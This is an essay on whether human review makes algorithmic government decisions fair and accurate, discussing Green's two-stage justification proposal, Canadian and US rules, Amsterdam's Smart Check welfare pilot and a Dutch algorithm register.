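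The operators made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged equipment that started the chain of failures. Managers had also told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a similar case involving the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*. Its touchscreen steering system showed which station had control in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. After the ship collided with another vessel, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

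Green's example from government is the Detroit police, who arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigation "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

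At that error rate, careful officers would still pursue many innocent people. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. If officers ruled out nine in ten of the wrong ones, they would still have about ten innocent people and at most four correct matches. Police could use such matches only as weak leads that need other evidence.

Green doesn't excuse the officers, who could have investigated properly. He argues that their share of the blame should depend on whether the department should have used the system and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch its errors. The chief and the companies made the decisions about the system but faced no comparable discipline in his account.

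### Deciding what the human is there to do

A legislature has to decide what human review is for before asking whether it works. Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely do this. Their paper identifies nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and one person may play several at once. The last column of this table lists ways an agency could check each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What would show that she does it |
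|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Decisions are better with her than without her |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She succeeds in a drill with a simulated failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Her reasons match how the decision was made |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a data record | That person had a real chance to be heard |
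| Accountability | Take responsibility | She had the power, information and time to decide otherwise |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Her presence is enough |
| Friction | Slow the process down | People have time to object before the decision takes effect |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | The job exists |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | They can reach her and get an answer they understand |

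Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, so the evidence about bad overrides gives Green's argument only limited support. A bail judge who predicts misconduct less accurately than an algorithm fails in the corrective role, but a defendant may still be entitled to have a person hear him and explain why he is going to jail. However, an official who explains a decision she had no power to change only makes it look as though somebody considered the case.

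The roles can also conflict, as they did when Poland's labour ministry gave clerks the final say but also wanted uniform decisions. If the law had specified the clerks' role, it would have been easier to see that the ministry's software discouraged them from performing it.

### Green's two stages

In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency writes a public justification for using the algorithm. The justification must first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology becomes.

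For uses that remain, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the evidence justifies trusting the algorithm, with stronger evidence needed when the stakes are higher. The agency must have tested the algorithm's accuracy and fairness on the task in question, using a sound measure of the outcome, and must disclose the code, the training data and how developers built the algorithm.

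| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot of individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit |

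This leaves room for full automation. If a trustworthy system applies a clear rule, adding a reviewer may only add mistakes.

If officials are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they do so successfully. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

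A review of more than 100 studies, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, supports testing the official and the algorithm together. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI had been better than the people, and gained accuracy where it had not. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still improve on people working alone. But the finding means that an agency can't assume an accurate algorithm and a competent official will make a better decision together.

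In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can refuse permission. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. American state and federal agencies could instead adapt the process they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them. That process is weaker than a council vote because the public can comment on a proposal but can't block it.

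### The cost of evidence and the cost of delay

Agencies will object that all this takes time and money. The cost depends heavily on what they have to prove.

Testing whether officials notice errors can take fairly little staff time. For example, an agency could give its reviewers 1,000 old files, of which 100 contain an output known to be wrong. At 15 minutes a file, the test would take 250 hours, which is small for a system that will handle tens of thousands of cases. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors, the true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. The other 900 files show how often reviewers replace a correct output with a wrong one.

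The test takes more files and more hours as the algorithm improves. Reviewers may be more alert when one file in ten is wrong than when one in 100 is, so errors in a realistic test have to be as rare as they will be in practice. At one in 100, the agency would need 10,000 files and 2,500 hours to include the same number of errors. Showing that review improves people's lives is even harder. The Colorado child-protection trial included thousands of children and was still inconclusive on whether injuries had fallen.

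Delaying a good algorithm also does harm. If the Colorado estimate is right, a county that waited a year to introduce the score would see about 40 more hospital admissions for injuries among every 1,000 children referred to it. Decisions made without an algorithm, which Green treats as the default, can also be biased or careless.

A long series of experiments on volunteers could delay a useful tool without predicting how staff will use it. A limited live trial would solve part of this problem. An agency could run a short laboratory test to find obvious faults, then seek permission to use the algorithm in a randomly chosen share of cases for a fixed period. Full approval would depend on the results. This departs from the sequence Green proposes, because real people would bear the risk before the evidence was complete. A live trial would also be unsuitable where a mistake could not be reversed.

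### Judgement in unusual cases

Another objection is that average results undervalue human judgement in cases the designers didn't foresee. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argued in 2020 that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. That is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can disregard the estimate.

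Such cases barely affect an average. Suppose 10 claimants in 1,000 have circumstances that the software cannot record, and officials correct all 10 decisions but wrongly change 15 correct decisions in ordinary cases. A test that counts errors would show five more with review than without it. But the 10 might otherwise have lost their homes, while the 15 had to wait a week for a small payment.

Green's grid partly allows for this by giving humans more control over kinds of decision that need more judgement. But the need for judgement also varies within one kind of decision. Most childcare-benefit claims need only arithmetic, but a claim needs judgement when a family can't document €200 of its costs and would lose €9,000 under the rules. A single classification for childcare benefit can't fit both kinds of claim.

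The agency could therefore test its reviewers separately on unusual files and give more weight to the worst mistakes. It could also automate ordinary claims and let claimants ask for an official with the time and authority to depart from the rule. Asking would help only claimants who know they can, so officials would also need to look for unusual cases themselves.

### Rules for agencies in Canada and the United States

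Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little impact that are easy to reverse, and Level IV covers those with very high impact that may be irreversible. Agencies must publish the results.

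The duties increase with the level. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without an official's direct involvement. At the higher two, the 2021 text that Green quotes requires humans to intervene at specific points and to make the final decision. The directive also requires outside experts to review systems above the lowest level, and the most serious systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government has since revised the directive, including in 2025, but has kept the four levels.

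This resembles Green's first stage, but ministers take the public's place in the second. The main gap is in what agencies test. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* that an earlier version of the directive required agencies to test the algorithm for bias on its own, even when a human had to make the final decision.

Her research with two colleagues uses a formal model to show that removing a characteristic such as ethnicity from an algorithm can leave disparities unchanged, or even widen them, when the official is biased. For example, an official who wrongly believes that migrants are more likely to commit fraud has less reason to adjust a score if she knows it already accounts for nationality. If the designers left nationality out, she may add her own penalty, making the decisions worse even though the algorithm would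 pass a test for bias.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It calls an AI system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide for human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must stop using a system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

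Giving someone the power to stop a system improves on a rule that only adds a reviewer. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion article about federal agencies, argues that someone must have the authority to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. A caseworker can override individual outputs but usually cannot suspend the system or take responsibility for its failures.

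The memorandum asks agencies to seek feedback from the public, but the public cannot refuse permission for an AI system. Agencies have published compliance plans and lists of the AI they use. These let outsiders see which systems an agency regards as high-impact, but an entry confirming that staff received training does not show that they catch errors. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it would not cover Michigan's fraud software, Allegheny's screening tool or the risk scores in county courts.

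### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam came close to following Green's first stage with Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped it would be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers' suspicions. Investigators would still examine the flagged applications, so a person would remain in the loop. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation and published their findings in 2025.

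The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefit claims and assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. When the city tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Other facts can act as proxies for nationality, and the model was trained on earlier investigations in which staff chose whom to suspect. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which largely removed the disparity in their tests.

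The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare. Its members objected to the project itself because they did not want the city to treat applicants as potential fraudsters. After the childcare-benefit scandal, they also had little reason to trust a fairer version of the same idea. The city still ran a live pilot from April to July 2023.

In the pilot, the model was biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

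The city ran the pilot to test the system and abandoned the system when the results were bad, which is how Green wants evidence to be used. Tests on old data had missed the new bias, which supports requiring a live trial. An investigator reviewing one file at a time would have had little chance of noticing that women were over-represented among the people wrongly flagged.

Amsterdam had no equivalent of Green's second stage for the people most affected. The Participation Council could advise against the system but not block it, and the city stopped the pilot because the model performed badly, not because welfare recipients opposed it. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have adopted the system despite their objections. Giving welfare recipients a veto over every anti-fraud measure would be hard to defend, because taxpayers have an interest too. But a citywide vote might not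 protect them any better, since most voters will never apply for welfare.

### What a public register leaves out

Public approval means little if people cannot tell how a system works. Many Dutch authorities list their algorithms in online registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in an unnamed city's register. The entry describes Avola, software that applies welfare law to an applicant's data and recommends whether to find the person eligible, and stresses that a caseworker makes the decision.

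The researchers asked eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations to map who controlled the system and where it could fail, starting from the entry. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, and if they disagreed with Avola, they might have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check. The researchers did not observe caseworkers, so it is unknown how strongly these pressures affect them. The Polish clerks faced similar pressures, and a register could truthfully have said that they, too, made the decisions.

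The entry also stated that the city had assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not give the findings. When the city let the researchers read the rights assessment, they found no evidence of violations. But the only answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a number, not even the city can tell whether caseworkers catch most of the errors or hardly any.

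The city passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, which could make patterns across complaints hard to spot. De Troya and colleagues could not establish whether anyone analyses complaints together. If nobody does, ten caseworkers could each correct the same fault once without anyone asking the developer to fix it.

This was a small study of one system, and other registers may be better. Its participants were unusually well qualified to understand the entry, but it raised more questions for them than it answered. The researchers suggest writing registers partly for ombudsmen, journalists and campaign groups, who can investigate on other people's behalf. They also warn that city staff already struggle to produce the documents.

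A more useful entry would not have to be much longer. For Avola, it could state the average time caseworkers spend on a file, how often they reject the recommendation, what they must do when they reject it, and how many planted errors they caught in the latest test. The city would have to collect those figures first.
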